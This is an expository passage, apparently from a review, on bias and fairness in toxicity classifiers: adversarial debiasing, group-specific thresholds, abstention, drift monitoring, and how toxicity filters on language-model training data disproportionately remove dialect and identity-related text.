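Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert (2026), in *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization*, applied gradient reversal to RoBERTa on HateXplain, a dataset in which annotators marked the words that justified each label. They scored how well the words that most influenced the classifier matched the marked words, and compared the average scores for posts about eight groups. Adding only the adversary reduced the difference between the best and worst groups from 0.058 to 0.036, while accuracy rose from 74.8% to 75.9%.

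They then varied λ in a fuller version of the system that also trained on the marked words. Raising λ from 0.1 to 1.0 cut the difference from 0.048 to 0.024, while accuracy stayed between 75.8% and 76.3%. These results are good, but they concern the reasons behind a classifier's decisions. Talukdar and colleagues stress that fair explanations and fair predictions are separate goals, so the experiment is not evidence that false positive rates became more equal.

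### A lower limit on errors

Hiding the group completely has a cost that better training can't avoid. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that if a classifier's decisions are independent of group, then

error rate in group A + error rate in group B ≥ |toxic share in A − toxic share in B|.

If a share p of a group's texts is toxic and the classifier flags a share q, its error rate on that group is at least |p − q|. Independence means that q is the same in both groups. The two error rates therefore add up to at least |p_A − q| + |p_B − q|, which is at least |p_A − p_B|.

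Suppose that, according to the labels, 60% of AAE tweets and 30% of WAE tweets are toxic. If a classifier flags 45% of each, it must miss at least 15 toxic tweets in every 100 AAE tweets and flag at least 15 harmless tweets in every 100 WAE tweets. The two error rates add up to at least 30%. If it flags 30% of each instead, it could classify every WAE tweet correctly, but its error rate for AAE would be at least 30%.

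Biased labels inflate this limit. If annotators mislabeled a third of the AAE tweets they marked as toxic, the true toxic share is 40% in AAE and 30% in WAE, so the real limit is 10% instead of 30%. A classifier that judged every tweet correctly would then show a 20% error rate on AAE when tested against the annotators' labels. Some of the apparent accuracy loss from adversarial training may therefore occur because the classifier stops repeating the annotators' mistakes.

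Adversarial training rarely achieves full independence, so Zhao and Gordon also proved a weaker limit. The two groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference in their toxic shares minus the difference in their flagged shares. If the classifier in the example flags 50% of AAE tweets and 35% of WAE tweets, the minimum sum of the error rates, measured against the labels, drops from 30% to 15%.

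They tested the tradeoff on the same kind of census data that Zhang and colleagues used, where 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women earned at least $50,000:

| Weight on the adversary | Overall error | Sum of the two error rates | Difference in predicted high earners |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 27.5% | 18.9 points |
| 1 | 16.2% | 28.6% | 11.3 points |
| 5 | 16.6% | 29.5% | 3.2 points |
| 50 | 20.1% | 36.0% | 2.8 points |

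Raising the weight to 5 almost eliminated the difference in predictions and added 0.9 points to the overall error. Raising it further to 50 added 3.5 points of error with almost no further benefit. The difference between the error rates for men and women stayed between 10.6 and 11.6 points at every weight.

The limit does not apply to equalized odds. In the example, a perfect classifier flags 60% of one group and 30% of the other, but its false positive rate is zero for both. If the developer wants equal error rates, an adversary that predicts dialect across all texts therefore pushes the classifier toward the wrong goal. The adversary should predict dialect only among texts with the same toxicity label.

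In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) compared hiding the group among all examples with hiding it only among examples with the same label. They tested both on five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks, after deliberately widening the differences between groups. They mostly used a technique other than adversaries, but the argument applies to adversaries as well. Hiding the group among all examples widened the gap in error rates in four of the seven cases. On one dataset, the gap grew from 0.05 to 0.31 and AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.71. Hiding it only among examples with the same label narrowed the gap in six of the seven cases, and AUROC on that dataset fell only to 0.89. No method hid the group completely.

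This also helps explain why balancing the labels helped Iftimie and Zinn. When both dialects have the same share of toxic tweets in the training data, the limit is zero, and an encoder can drop dialect without losing information about the label. The benefit may not fully carry over to real tweets, where the labels are unbalanced. Parikh and colleagues proved that hiding the group among all examples stops working when the shares change, while hiding it within each label still works if the texts within each label stay the same.

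For toxicity, however, hiding dialect within each label depends on the labels being correct. If annotators have marked a friendly AAE tweet as toxic, the method trains the classifier to flag it as reliably as a real insult in WAE. Error rates measured against these labels can then be equal across dialects while AAE speakers still have harmless tweets removed.

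## Setting thresholds by group and by case

Relabeling and adversarial debiasing both require training a new classifier. A platform that gets its toxicity scores from another company can't do that, but it can still choose the decision threshold. Moving a single threshold does little to make errors more equal between dialects. *How AI Fails* (2025) plots a classifier's false positive rate (FPR) at every threshold, and the rate is higher for African American English (AAE) than for standard American English except at the extremes, where the classifier flags every text or none. With a separate threshold for each dialect, however, a platform can choose one FPR and set each group's threshold to produce it.

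### One threshold per group

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, described how to do this with any classifier that produces scores:

1. Collect labeled texts from each group and score them with the existing classifier.
2. Draw a separate ROC curve for each group and note which threshold produces each point.
3. Choose which error rate to equalize, and pick a point with the same rate on every curve.
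4. For each new text, find out its group and apply that group's threshold.

The fourth step needs only the text's score and its group. (AUROC adaptation also relies on ROC curves, but it uses the area under them to scale a generator's neurons and sets no decision threshold.)

Hardt and his coauthors mostly had in mind decisions such as loans, where a positive decision benefits the person. Their "equal opportunity" rule therefore equalizes the true positive rate (TPR), so that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in every group. In moderation, a positive decision removes someone's text. This does the most harm to people who wrote something harmless, so the corresponding rule equalizes the FPR.

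An invented example shows what this can cost. Two groups each post 900 harmless and 100 toxic texts, and the classifier gives group B's texts higher scores:

| Group | Threshold | False alarms | FPR | Toxic texts caught | Toxic texts missed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 45 of 900 | 5% | 80 of 100 | 20% | 93.5% |
| B | 0.5 | 180 of 900 | 20% | 90 of 100 | 10% | 81% |
| B | 0.8 | 45 of 900 | 5% | 55 of 100 | 45% | 91% |

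Raising group B's threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 equalizes the FPR across groups and improves accuracy for group B by 10 points, because harmless texts outnumber toxic ones nine to one and false alarms make up most of the errors. But the share of toxic texts missed rises from 10% to 45%. The change avoids 135 false alarms but lets through 35 more toxic texts. This is worthwhile only if a missed toxic text does less than about four times as much harm as a false alarm.

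Who is harmed by those 35 texts depends on how the platform defines the groups. If group B consists of texts in a certain dialect, the extra toxic texts are written by speakers of that dialect and may be aimed at anyone. If it consists of texts that mention Muslims, many of the extra toxic texts will be attacks on Muslims. A higher threshold then protects people who discuss Islam or their own faith from being wrongly flagged, but it also exposes Muslims to more abuse.

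### Why equalized odds may need a lottery

After the change, the classifier has the same FPR for both groups but does not satisfy equalized odds, because it catches 80% of the toxic texts in group A and only 55% in group B. Each threshold puts a group at one point on its own ROC curve, so two thresholds can satisfy equalized odds only where the curves meet. The curves may meet only at the ends, where the classifier flags everything or nothing.

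Hardt and colleagues get around this by making some decisions at random. In group B, a platform could flag every text above 0.8, none below 0.5, and a randomly chosen five sevenths of the texts in between. It would catch 55 + 5/7 × 35 = 80 toxic texts, as many as in group A, with 45 + 5/7 × 135 ≈ 141 false alarms, an FPR of about 16%. Randomly mixing two thresholds can reach any point on the straight line between their points on the curve.

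Random decisions can't give group B both the FPR and the TPR of group A, because no mixture of its thresholds is that good, so matching the two groups means making group A's results worse. To bring group A to an FPR of 5% and a TPR of 55%, the platform could apply the 0.5 threshold to a random two thirds of its texts, flag another 1 in 60 regardless of score, and leave the rest up. On average, this produces 30 + 15 = 45 false alarms and catches 53.3 + 1.7 = 55 toxic texts. In group A, 25 more toxic texts stay up, and nobody in group B is better off. Two people who post the same insult may also get different decisions by chance.

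Hardt and his coauthors argue that this loss gives the organization using the classifier a reason to collect better data about the group on which it performs worst, because equalized odds limits its performance on every group to what it achieves on that one. The argument is weaker for moderation than for lending, because a bank loses money on its own bad loans, while much of the harm from a missed insult falls on the person who reads it.

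Random decisions are unnecessary when both groups have the same ROC curve but reach each point on it at different thresholds. If a classifier adds 0.1 to every score in one dialect, raising that dialect's threshold by 0.1 restores both error rates exactly. Group thresholds work best against a uniform shift like this. If the classifier also separates toxic from harmless texts less accurately within one group, no threshold can correct that.

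Vummintala, Das and Gujar (2025), in *FROC*, extended the use of random decisions to every threshold at once, so that a platform can change its threshold later without repeating the procedure. At each threshold, their method requires

|FPR in A − FPR in B| + |TPR in A − TPR in B| ≤ ε.

The method leaves the lower ROC curve unchanged and moves the higher one toward it until they differ by at most ε. On US census data, the largest difference between the curves for men and women was 0.08. With ε set to 0.05, accuracy fell by less than 0.1%. Accuracy fell by at most 2% across all the experiments, none of which used text.

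For toxicity, this form of fairness could be perverse. In the invented example, group B has the lower curve and an FPR of 20% at a threshold of 0.5. The method would leave that rate unchanged and raise group A's from 5% to at least 15%. Group B would benefit only if the platform also changed the threshold.

### Group thresholds against fairness training

Setting a separate threshold for each group after training can work at least as well as training a fair classifier. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) trained 11,000 models on census and medical survey data, some with ordinary training and others with one of five fairness methods. They then took the most accurate model and gave each group its own threshold. At every level of fairness, it matched or beat the accuracy of all the others.

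Cruz and Hardt thought earlier comparisons had been unfair to group thresholds for two reasons. Researchers often required thresholds to equalize error rates exactly while letting other methods do so approximately, and they compared methods built on models of different quality. Cruz and Hardt therefore allowed the same difference in error rates for all methods. To see how good each fair model's underlying scores were, they also "unprocessed" it by choosing the group thresholds that maximize its accuracy without any fairness requirement.

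The result may not carry over to toxicity. Hardt and colleagues proved that group thresholds are nearly optimal if the scores are close to the best possible predictions. Cruz and Hardt think scores are likely to be that close for tables of census data, but they did not test text, where classifiers probably fall further short. Still, their work points to a missing comparison in the adversarial experiments on tweets, which compared debiased classifiers with ordinary ones, but not with ordinary ones that had a separate threshold for each dialect.

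Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, used mathematics to find decision rules that no other rule can beat on both fairness and usefulness. If fairness is measured by a single rate such as FPR or TPR, the best rules apply a fixed threshold to each group, without randomization. This holds however a developer builds the system. In one example, a model trained to be fair applied different thresholds to different groups although it was not given anyone's group. Fairness training may therefore produce group thresholds even when the developer objects to them on principle.

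Some other measures, such as equal precision, lead to strange rules. Equal precision requires that the same share of flagged texts be toxic in every group. In the invented example, precision is 64% in group A and 55% in group B after the threshold change. According to Wilms and Heitz, the best way to equalize precision can be to set an upper limit on the score, so that the system acts on less likely cases and skips more likely ones. A moderator would then remove borderline texts from group A and leave up the ones most likely to be toxic.

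### Sixty thresholds for AI-written text

In *Group-Adaptive Threshold Optimization for Robust AI-Generated Text Detection*, Jung, Fuertes-Panizo and colleagues (2026) present FairOPT, an algorithm for learning group thresholds. They tested it on detectors of AI-generated text, not on toxicity classifiers, so a false positive in their experiments is a human-written text that a detector attributes to AI.

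They divided texts by length, writing style, formality and positive or negative sentiment, which gave 60 groups. Other programs assigned the style (one of five personality traits) and the sentiment. For each group, FairOPT tries to reduce

loss = −accuracy + κ × max(0, β − F1).

The second term penalizes an F1 score below the minimum β, set at 0.25, and κ is the size of the penalty. The algorithm tries a slightly higher and a slightly lower threshold, moves toward the one with the lower loss, and repeats. It stops when the thresholds settle, every group meets the minimum accuracy and F1, and the groups differ by no more than 0.2 on each fairness measure. Fairness is not part of the loss, so it affects when the search stops but not which way a threshold moves.

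Jung and colleagues learned the thresholds from the scores of one detector, based on RoBERTa-large, and applied them to nine detectors. The table gives the average difference between the highest and lowest groups:

| | Threshold of 0.5 for all | FairOPT |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in FPR | 0.947 | 0.431 |
| Larger of the differences in FPR and TPR | 0.850 | 0.638 |
| Difference in share flagged | 0.973 | 0.677 |
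| Difference in precision | 0.913 | 0.733 |
| Accuracy | 63.8% | 63.4% |

The FairOPT paper reports that disparity fell by 27.4% overall with hardly any loss of accuracy, but its detailed results are much less favorable. All 60 learned thresholds lie between 0.936 and 0.997, so every group's threshold was very strict and the detectors flagged far fewer texts. The average F1 score fell from about 0.51 to 0.39. For the RoBERTa-large detector, it fell from about 0.44 to 0.07, well below the minimum that the algorithm was supposed to enforce.

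E5LoRA, the detector whose fairness improved most, had an F1 score of zero because it no longer caught any AI-written text. A detector that flags nothing has the same FPR and TPR in every group. Accuracy did not reveal this failure because half the texts were human-written, and a detector that labels every text as human still scores about 50%. DeskLib, the most accurate detector, remained useful, with an F1 score of about 0.89 instead of 0.91, but its disparity rose on one dataset, fell on another and barely changed on the third.

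Jung and colleagues compared FairOPT with shared thresholds of 0.5 and 0.29. A shared threshold of about 0.98 would have been a better control because it might have produced most of the same reduction. Without it, the experiment gives little evidence that adapting thresholds to groups helped. Anyone who tries the algorithm on toxicity should include this control and report the share of toxic texts caught in each group.

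### Three ways of training a toxicity classifier

Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, tested group thresholds on toxicity directly. He used 200,000 of the Civil Comments, 8% of them toxic, and set aside 20,000 for testing. He trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, in three ways:

- Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over all comments.
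- Reweighting gives rare groups more influence. Each comment gets the weight N ÷ (G × n), up to a maximum of 50, where N is the number of comments, G the number of groups and n the number in the comment's own group. Toxic and harmless comments about the same identity count as separate groups.
- Group DRO (distributionally robust optimization) keeps changing the weights during training. It multiplies each group's weight by exp(0.001 × the group's current loss), so groups on which the classifier does badly gain influence.

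The ordinary classifier looked very good overall, with an AUROC of 0.940 and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.013, but it did much worse on comments that mentioned an identity. The table shows results for comments about white people and Muslims. The calibration gap is the group's ECE minus the ECE for comments that mention no identity. The error gap is the same difference in error rate.

| | Ordinary | Reweighted | Group DRO |
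|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, all comments | 0.940 | 0.926 | 0.928 |
| ECE, all comments | 0.013 | 0.042 | 0.134 |
| BPSN AUC, white | 0.780 | 0.884 | 0.866 |
| BNSP AUC, white | 0.948 | 0.830 | 0.855 |
| Calibration gap, white | +0.077 | +0.232 | +0.017 |
| Calibration gap, Muslim | +0.061 | +0.092 | −0.014 |
| Error gap, white | +0.199 | +0.217 | +0.205 |
| Error gap, Muslim | +0.093 | +0.069 | +0.070 |

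For all eight identities tested, both fairness methods raised BPSN AUC, which is low when harmless comments about a group score too high. But they lowered BNSP AUC wherever there were enough toxic comments to measure it, so toxic comments about those groups became harder to tell from harmless comments that weren't about them. The AUROC within each group hardly changed, so the methods had mostly shifted the groups' scores relative to other comments without getting better at recognizing toxicity.

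The effects on calibration were worse. Reweighting tripled the calibration gap for comments about white people. Group DRO removed the significant gaps, but only because its scores became unreliable for all comments, including those that mentioned no identity.

Surana then tried temperature scaling, a standard way to repair calibration. It divides the classifier's raw outputs by a number T before converting them to probabilities. A T above 1 moves every score toward 0.5, and a T below 1 moves every score away from it. The best T was 1.0 for all three classifiers, which leaves the scores unchanged. Because the same T applies to every comment, temperature scaling can't lower one group's scores without changing the others.

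### Thresholds by identity on Civil Comments

For each identity, Surana searched for the threshold between 0.1 and 0.9 that brought its total error closest to the background's. He chose the thresholds on 20,000 validation comments and tested them on another 20,000, using the ordinary classifier:

| Comments mentioning | Number in test | Error gap at 0.5 | Error gap with own threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
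| White people | 276 | +0.199 | +0.197 |
| Muslims | 247 | +0.093 | +0.112 |
| Christians | 474 | +0.038 | +0.030 |
| Women | 566 | +0.036 | +0.047 |
| Men | 506 | +0.051 | +0.047 |

The gap barely changed for white people and widened for Muslims and women. Surana concludes that thresholds can't repair this kind of bias. He says the classifier scores most harmless comments near zero but scores a few as high as toxic ones, so no threshold can separate those few from the toxic comments. One of his examples is the remark that police shoot white people about half as often as Black people, which the ordinary classifier scored at 0.68.

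His own figures fit this explanation poorly. Under ordinary training, only 0.5% of harmless comments about white people scored above 0.9, and none scored above 0.99. The share above 0.9 rose to 10.4% with reweighting and 9.3% with Group DRO, but he did not report group thresholds for those two classifiers. For the classifier he did test, a higher threshold could have avoided flagging nearly all the harmless comments about white people, though it would also have missed more toxic ones.

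The small number of comments is a simpler explanation for some of the results. A change of 0.002 among 276 comments amounts to about one comment, and a change of 0.019 among 247 to about five. The validation set was no larger than the test set, so a few unusual comments could also have determined which threshold looked best.

The choice of target matters more. Surana equalized total error, which combines false alarms and misses, so it depends on how many of a group's comments are toxic. His percentages imply that about a third of the comments about white people were toxic, compared with 8% overall. Suppose a classifier has an FPR of 3% and misses 30% of toxic comments in every group, which satisfies equalized odds. Its total error is then 0.92 × 3% + 0.08 × 30% = 5.2% where 8% of comments are toxic, and 2/3 × 3% + 1/3 × 30% = 12% where a third are. Surana's method would search for thresholds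 that close this gap of almost 7 points by making the FPRs and miss rates unequal across groups.

Thresholds chosen to equalize FPR would almost certainly have done so on the validation comments, because raising a threshold far enough can bring any group's FPR down to the background's. It remains open whether the rates would have stayed equal on new comments, and how many attacks the classifier would then have missed. The experiment is a weak test of group thresholds, but it is good evidence that a classifier can look well calibrated overall and be badly calibrated for particular groups.

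A threshold also depends on the data used to set it. When Surana ran the ordinary classifier on the social media posts in HateXplain, its AUROC fell from 0.940 to 0.564, so close to chance that no choice of thresholds could have made it useful there.

### Leaving uncertain cases to people

Instead of forcing a decision on every text, a platform can let the classifier abstain when it is unsure and send those texts to moderators. Surana defined confidence as the larger of p and 1 − p, where p is the toxicity score, so a score of 0.5 is the least confident. With the ordinary classifier, abstention greatly reduced the number of errors:

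| Share decided automatically | Error, all comments | Gap, white | Gap, Muslim | Gap, women | Gap, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.35% | +0.199 | +0.093 | +0.036 | +0.051 |
| 90% | 2.41% | +0.131 | +0.022 | +0.020 | +0.009 |
| 80% | 1.26% | +0.135 | +0.008 | +0.011 | −0.002 |
| 70% | 0.75% | +0.114 | +0.037 | +0.001 | −0.003 |

At 70% coverage, the classifier decides 14,000 of the 20,000 test comments and makes about 105 mistakes, compared with 1,070 when it decides them all. Moderators have to read the other 6,000. The gap almost disappears for women and men, but it is still 11.4 points for white people, so the classifier gets about 12% of those comments wrong, compared with less than 1% overall.

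Confident errors are a better explanation here than they were for thresholds, since abstention filters out the uncertain ones. But many of the remaining errors may be toxic comments scored near zero rather than false alarms, because so few harmless comments about white people scored above 0.9. Surana reports only total error, which doesn't separate the two. The sample is also small, with only 276 comments about white people before abstention, and each round removes more.

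*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) supports the general warning. It tested abstention on five datasets, including Civil Comments, where comments were grouped by toxicity and by whether they mentioned Christianity. Average accuracy rose on every dataset as the models abstained more, but the worst group's accuracy on Civil Comments sometimes rose a little and sometimes fell. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, abstaining on half the cases raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75%, but raised the next-worst group's from 77% to 95%. The worst groups had unusually many confident errors, which abstention does not remove.

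The two studies reached different results when combining Group DRO with abstention. Jones and colleagues found that after Group DRO training, abstention improved accuracy for every group. In Surana's experiment, the overall error rate rose as the Group DRO classifier abstained more. This is probably because Jones and colleagues' models had similar accuracy across groups before any abstention, while Surana's still had an error gap of 20.5 points for white people. He also acknowledges that comments mentioning no identity kept 83% of the group weight, so the method had hardly shifted weight to the small groups. His result is a reason to check error rates before adding abstention, but it doesn't show that the two methods can never work together.

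### Asking a model to judge again

A language model that scores toxicity can reconsider a doubtful case itself. Ren, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When to Invoke*, presented FairToT, a system that decides when to ask for a second judgment. It replaces the group named in a sentence with a placeholder and then with several different groups, such as Black people, white people and immigrants. The model scores every version, and FairToT calculates:

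- Sensitivity = score with a group named − score with the placeholder
- S = the variance of the sensitivities across groups, for one sentence
- E = the variance of one group's sensitivities across sentences, averaged over all groups
- Risk = 0.5 × min(S, 0.25) ÷ 0.25 + 0.5 × E

If the risk is 0.35 or more, FairToT sends all versions back to the model together. The new prompt instructs the model to check that only the group differs, judge the sentence without regard to the group, and then score each version.

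This trigger responds only to extreme differences. In an example from the paper, a model scores the same sentence 0.88 for Black people, 0.69 for white people and 0.82 for immigrants. The variance is 0.0063, which adds only 0.013 to the risk. E would have to be about 0.67 to reach the trigger, but the highest average in the main results is 0.24. FairToT would therefore not correct this example, which Ren and colleagues use to illustrate a correction.

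On a collection of tweets with implicit hate speech, the reported average S for GPT-3.5 fell from between 0.11 and 0.12 to about 0.0001 or less, and E fell from about 0.15 to between 0.015 and 0.035. These large drops mainly measure whether the model followed the instruction to give nearly equal scores. The second prompt tells it to keep the scores within 0.02 of each other and to add −0.01, 0 and +0.01 in turn. The variance of those three numbers is 0.000067, and most of the reported values of S after correction are close to this, between 0.000065 and 0.000075.

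Equal scores are not necessarily correct, since a model that gave every sentence 0.5 would have perfect values of S and E. Ren and colleagues did not measure accuracy or AUROC, and evaluated the system only on implicit hate speech, so they had no harmless sentences on which to measure an FPR. The instruction to give equal scores may also be wrong for sentences that repeat a stereotype about one particular group.

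It is also unclear how selective the system was. On the ToxiGen dataset, the average values of S and E before correction give a risk of about 0.15 to 0.2, far below the trigger. But the average S could not have fallen to 0.00007 if FairToT had left most of the sentences unchanged. Either the results after correction cover only the sentences that went back to the model, or nearly all the sentences went back.

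The detection step might still be useful without the second prompt. A large difference between versions of a sentence is a good reason to send the sentence to a moderator, who can decide whether the difference is justified. Someone would have to test a much lower trigger and count how many wrong decisions it catches.

### Keeping thresholds up to date

Even a well-chosen threshold becomes outdated as people change how they write. *DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that monitors text for such changes and updates the classifier. It uses one threshold for all texts, which must catch at least 85% of the toxic texts in the validation data. Among the thresholds that do, the system picks the one with the highest F1 score averaged over the toxic and harmless classes.

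Their second experiment shows the need for updates. They trained a classifier and set its threshold on Jigsaw's comments, then tested it on DynaHate, a collection of hate speech that people wrote to fool classifiers. With the same threshold, the classifier caught only 71.1% of the toxic texts.

DriftGuard compares new texts with older ones on several measures, including the mix of letter sequences, the share of texts that attack identity groups, the model's uncertainty and the share of texts that are toxic but missed. Any one of these measures can trigger an update. On later Civil Comments, the mix of letter sequences had changed by 0.08, below its trigger of 0.30, but the share of comments attacking an identity group had risen by 3.25 percentage points, more than six times its trigger. A platform that monitored only letter sequences would have missed this rise.

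An update trains the model on 800 new examples, mostly toxic texts it would miss and harmless texts it would flag, and then sets a new threshold. On Civil Comments, this raised the share of toxic texts caught from 84.5% to 87.8%. On DynaHate, that share rose from 71.1% to 85.2%, but the published figures imply that the false positive rate also rose, from about 63% to 71%. This can happen because the threshold is set to meet a target for toxic texts caught, with no limit on false positives.

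Xin and colleagues did not set thresholds by group or report error rates by group. A platform with group thresholds would have to run similar checks on each group separately, because a new slang term can change the scores in one dialect while barely changing the overall figures. The platform would also need fresh labels. DriftGuard's measure of attacks on identity groups was inactive on DynaHate because that dataset lacks the necessary annotations.

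### What a platform needs to know

To apply a group threshold, a platform has to know which group a text belongs to when it classifies the text. This is easiest when the groups are identities mentioned in the text, since a program can look for words such as "Muslim" or "gay". The program still needs a rule for texts that mention several identities. Surana assigned each comment to the first identity mentioned, so a comment about Black women counted toward only one group. People who learn that naming a group raises the threshold can also add its name to an insult to make it less likely to be flagged.

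Dialect is harder to establish. A platform can estimate it from the words in a text, as the researchers who studied the Founta tweets did, but it will make mistakes. Suppose it recognizes only 60% of the texts in group B from the invented example and applies the 0.5 threshold to the others. If recognition is independent of the toxicity score, group B's FPR will be 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 20% = 11%, not 5%. Recognition is probably worse for short texts, because they contain few clues. To treat writers of different races equally, the platform needs to know or guess each writer's race, which many people would not want it to do. Dialect is a poor substitute for race, since not all African Americans write in AAE.

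The platform also needs enough correct labels from every group. With 900 harmless texts, a measured FPR of 5% has a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points. With 180, the margin is about 3.2 points. Wrong labels cause an error that more data won't reduce. Suppose 20 of the 100 group B texts labeled toxic are actually harmless, and the classifier flags 15 of those 20 at a threshold of 0.8. The true FPR is then (45 + 15) ÷ 920 = 6.5%, although the FPR measured from the labels is 5%.

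Finally, a group may be the wrong unit for setting thresholds. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) reports that the language model GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of non-hateful statements about Black people, compared with at most 3.6% for other groups. In eight of the 13 errors, Black speakers used a reclaimed slur, a former insult that members of a group now use among themselves. When the researchers compared statements with the same wording, the differences between groups in false positives shrank toward zero, but those in missed hate speech remained. Raising the threshold for every statement about Black people would let more hateful statements through to fix a problem concentrated in one kind of sentence. It would be better to teach the classifier how people use reclaimed slurs, or to send only the sentences containing them to moderators who know the community.

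## Filtering training data and steering generation with toxicity scores

Moderation platforms use toxicity scores to decide what to do with individual texts, but developers can also use them to change what a language model writes. They can remove high-scoring documents before training, keep the documents but tag them, or leave the trained model unchanged and adjust its next-word probabilities as it writes. Errors in the scores then affect the model's output, which is harder to notice than a deleted comment because users never see the text a model hasn't learned to write.

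### Removing high-scoring documents

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on each of four versions of C4, a large collection of web pages. One version was complete, and the other three left out documents that Perspective scored above 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 respectively. Each model then generated 25 continuations of each prompt in RealToxicityPrompts. The last two columns give the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation.

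| Highest score allowed | Documents kept | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100% | 44% | 87% |
| 0.2 | 85% | 28% | 63% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 20% | 56% |
| 0.05 | 22% | 17% | 41% |

Filtering reduced toxic output, but nearly everything the strictest filter removed was text that Perspective rated as probably harmless, since only 0.6% of the documents in C4 scored 0.5 or more. The mildest filter removed 15% of the documents and achieved more than half of the improvement on non-toxic prompts.

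The model trained on the remaining 22% predicted ordinary text about as well as a model a third its size trained on all of C4. On LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, its accuracy fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. Its loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, rose by 0.17 on the least toxic documents (about 19% higher perplexity) and by 0.90 on the most toxic ones (about 2.5 times the perplexity). Some of this damage may come from less varied data, since the comparison was with all of C4 and not with a random 22% of it.

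Filtering also harmed the model's predictions more for some groups than others. Before filtering, the model predicted Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412, but filtering raised the loss more for women. Among ethnic groups, sentences about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss before filtering and the largest increase after it. Tweets in African American English (AAE) had a loss of 5.53 before filtering, compared with 4.77 for white-aligned English (WAE), and filtering widened that gap.

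A small difference in loss would not have proved that the filter was fair. Welbl and colleagues showed this for a system that generates texts until a classifier accepts one. If the classifier accepts every text with a probability of at least ε, the loss per token on a text of n tokens rises by at most −ln(ε) ÷ n. Suppose it accepts texts about women with probability 0.01 and all other texts with probability 1. On a text of 100 tokens, the loss rises by at most 0.046, or about 5% in perplexity, although the system has almost stopped writing about women.

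### False alarms after detoxification

Welbl and colleagues also asked people to rate the models' output. The raters agreed that filtering had reduced toxicity, but they judged most of the texts with high toxicity scores from the strongly detoxified models to be harmless. Among the most heavily filtered model's texts that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay".

This happens partly because a larger share of flagged texts are harmless when toxic text is rare. Suppose a classifier flags 80% of toxic texts and 1% of harmless ones. If 5% of a model's output is toxic, about 81% of the flagged texts are toxic. If detoxification cuts the toxic share to 0.5%, only about 29% are. A developer who keeps optimizing against the same classifier will then mostly suppress harmless text.

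False alarms also affected the comparison of dialects. When the heavily filtered model was prompted with tweets, Perspective flagged at least one continuation as toxic for 22% of AAE prompts and 14% of WAE prompts. Human raters judged 100 continuations per dialect and gave average toxicity scores of 0.02 for AAE and 0.04 for WAE, a difference well within the margin of error.

### Whose texts current filters remove

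Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) later tested a wider range of filters in *Data Caricatures*, running 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on equal numbers of web texts in AAE and mainstream English. Thirteen of the filters were more likely to remove the AAE texts. AAE made up at most 0.18% of the documents in any of the 12 training collections they examined.

Part of this result may be due to spam rather than dialect. A program had picked out the AAE texts, and three AAE speakers read a sample of its choices from C4. They found features of AAE in only 23% of the texts that the program had rated at least 90% likely to be AAE. Many of the others were lists of search terms and musicians' names, which a good filter should remove. Keeping more of the texts with AAE features would not be enough either, because the speakers thought that about half of the C4 texts with these features that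 had passed a word filter were probably not by native speakers.

Filters also differ in whose text they remove. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) applied seven filters to web sentences that named a person. A list of mostly sexual words removed 4.2% of the sentences about Western women and 2.3% of those about Western men. Perspective removed almost the same share of each, 0.13% and 0.11%. A filter that keeps pages resembling approved web text had the opposite effect from the word list, removing 33.1% of the sentences about Western women and 44.6% of those about Western men. This result fits poorly with the paper's conclusion that filters affect women most.

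*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up audit, examined four training-data filters and three guardrails, which are models that check a chatbot's prompts and replies. One guardrail, Llama Guard, flagged 38.1% of sentences that mentioned transgender people and 21.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. The other two guardrails showed the same pattern, and all three flagged mentions of women more often than mentions of men.

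These rates cover only sentences that at least one training filter had already flagged, so they do not measure how often a guardrail would flag an ordinary sentence about a transgender person. Llama Guard also flagged 95.9% of the sentences mentioning Central Americans, but the list of sexual words matched 99.3% of the same sentences, so the cause may be their sexual vocabulary rather than the nationality.

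Two linguistics students reviewed 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged. For example, one filter had flagged a description of how doctors examine warts. Filters are wrong less often than this in general, since the sample deliberately included many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed. But the review does show that people and filters often disagree on doubtful cases.

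### What developers disclose

Outsiders can rarely tell which filters developers applied to a commercial model's training data. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and found that developers had become less open over time. The reports on Qwen and Gemma mention toxicity classifiers, but Gemma's describes its filtering only in general terms. Llama 3's developers detected toxic text without removing it and used the information later. The reports on GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2 don't mention filtering for harmful content, although the companies may have done it.

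The developers of the open model Olmo were a rare exception because they published their filter and tested it on several dialects of English. The survey ends with models from around the start of 2025, so it provides little evidence about how developers treat hateful text in the models they sell now.

### Keeping some toxic text on purpose

A model that has seen little toxic text may be harder to steer away from it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* by training billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of C4 plus different amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. Any differences between the models therefore came from the added text.

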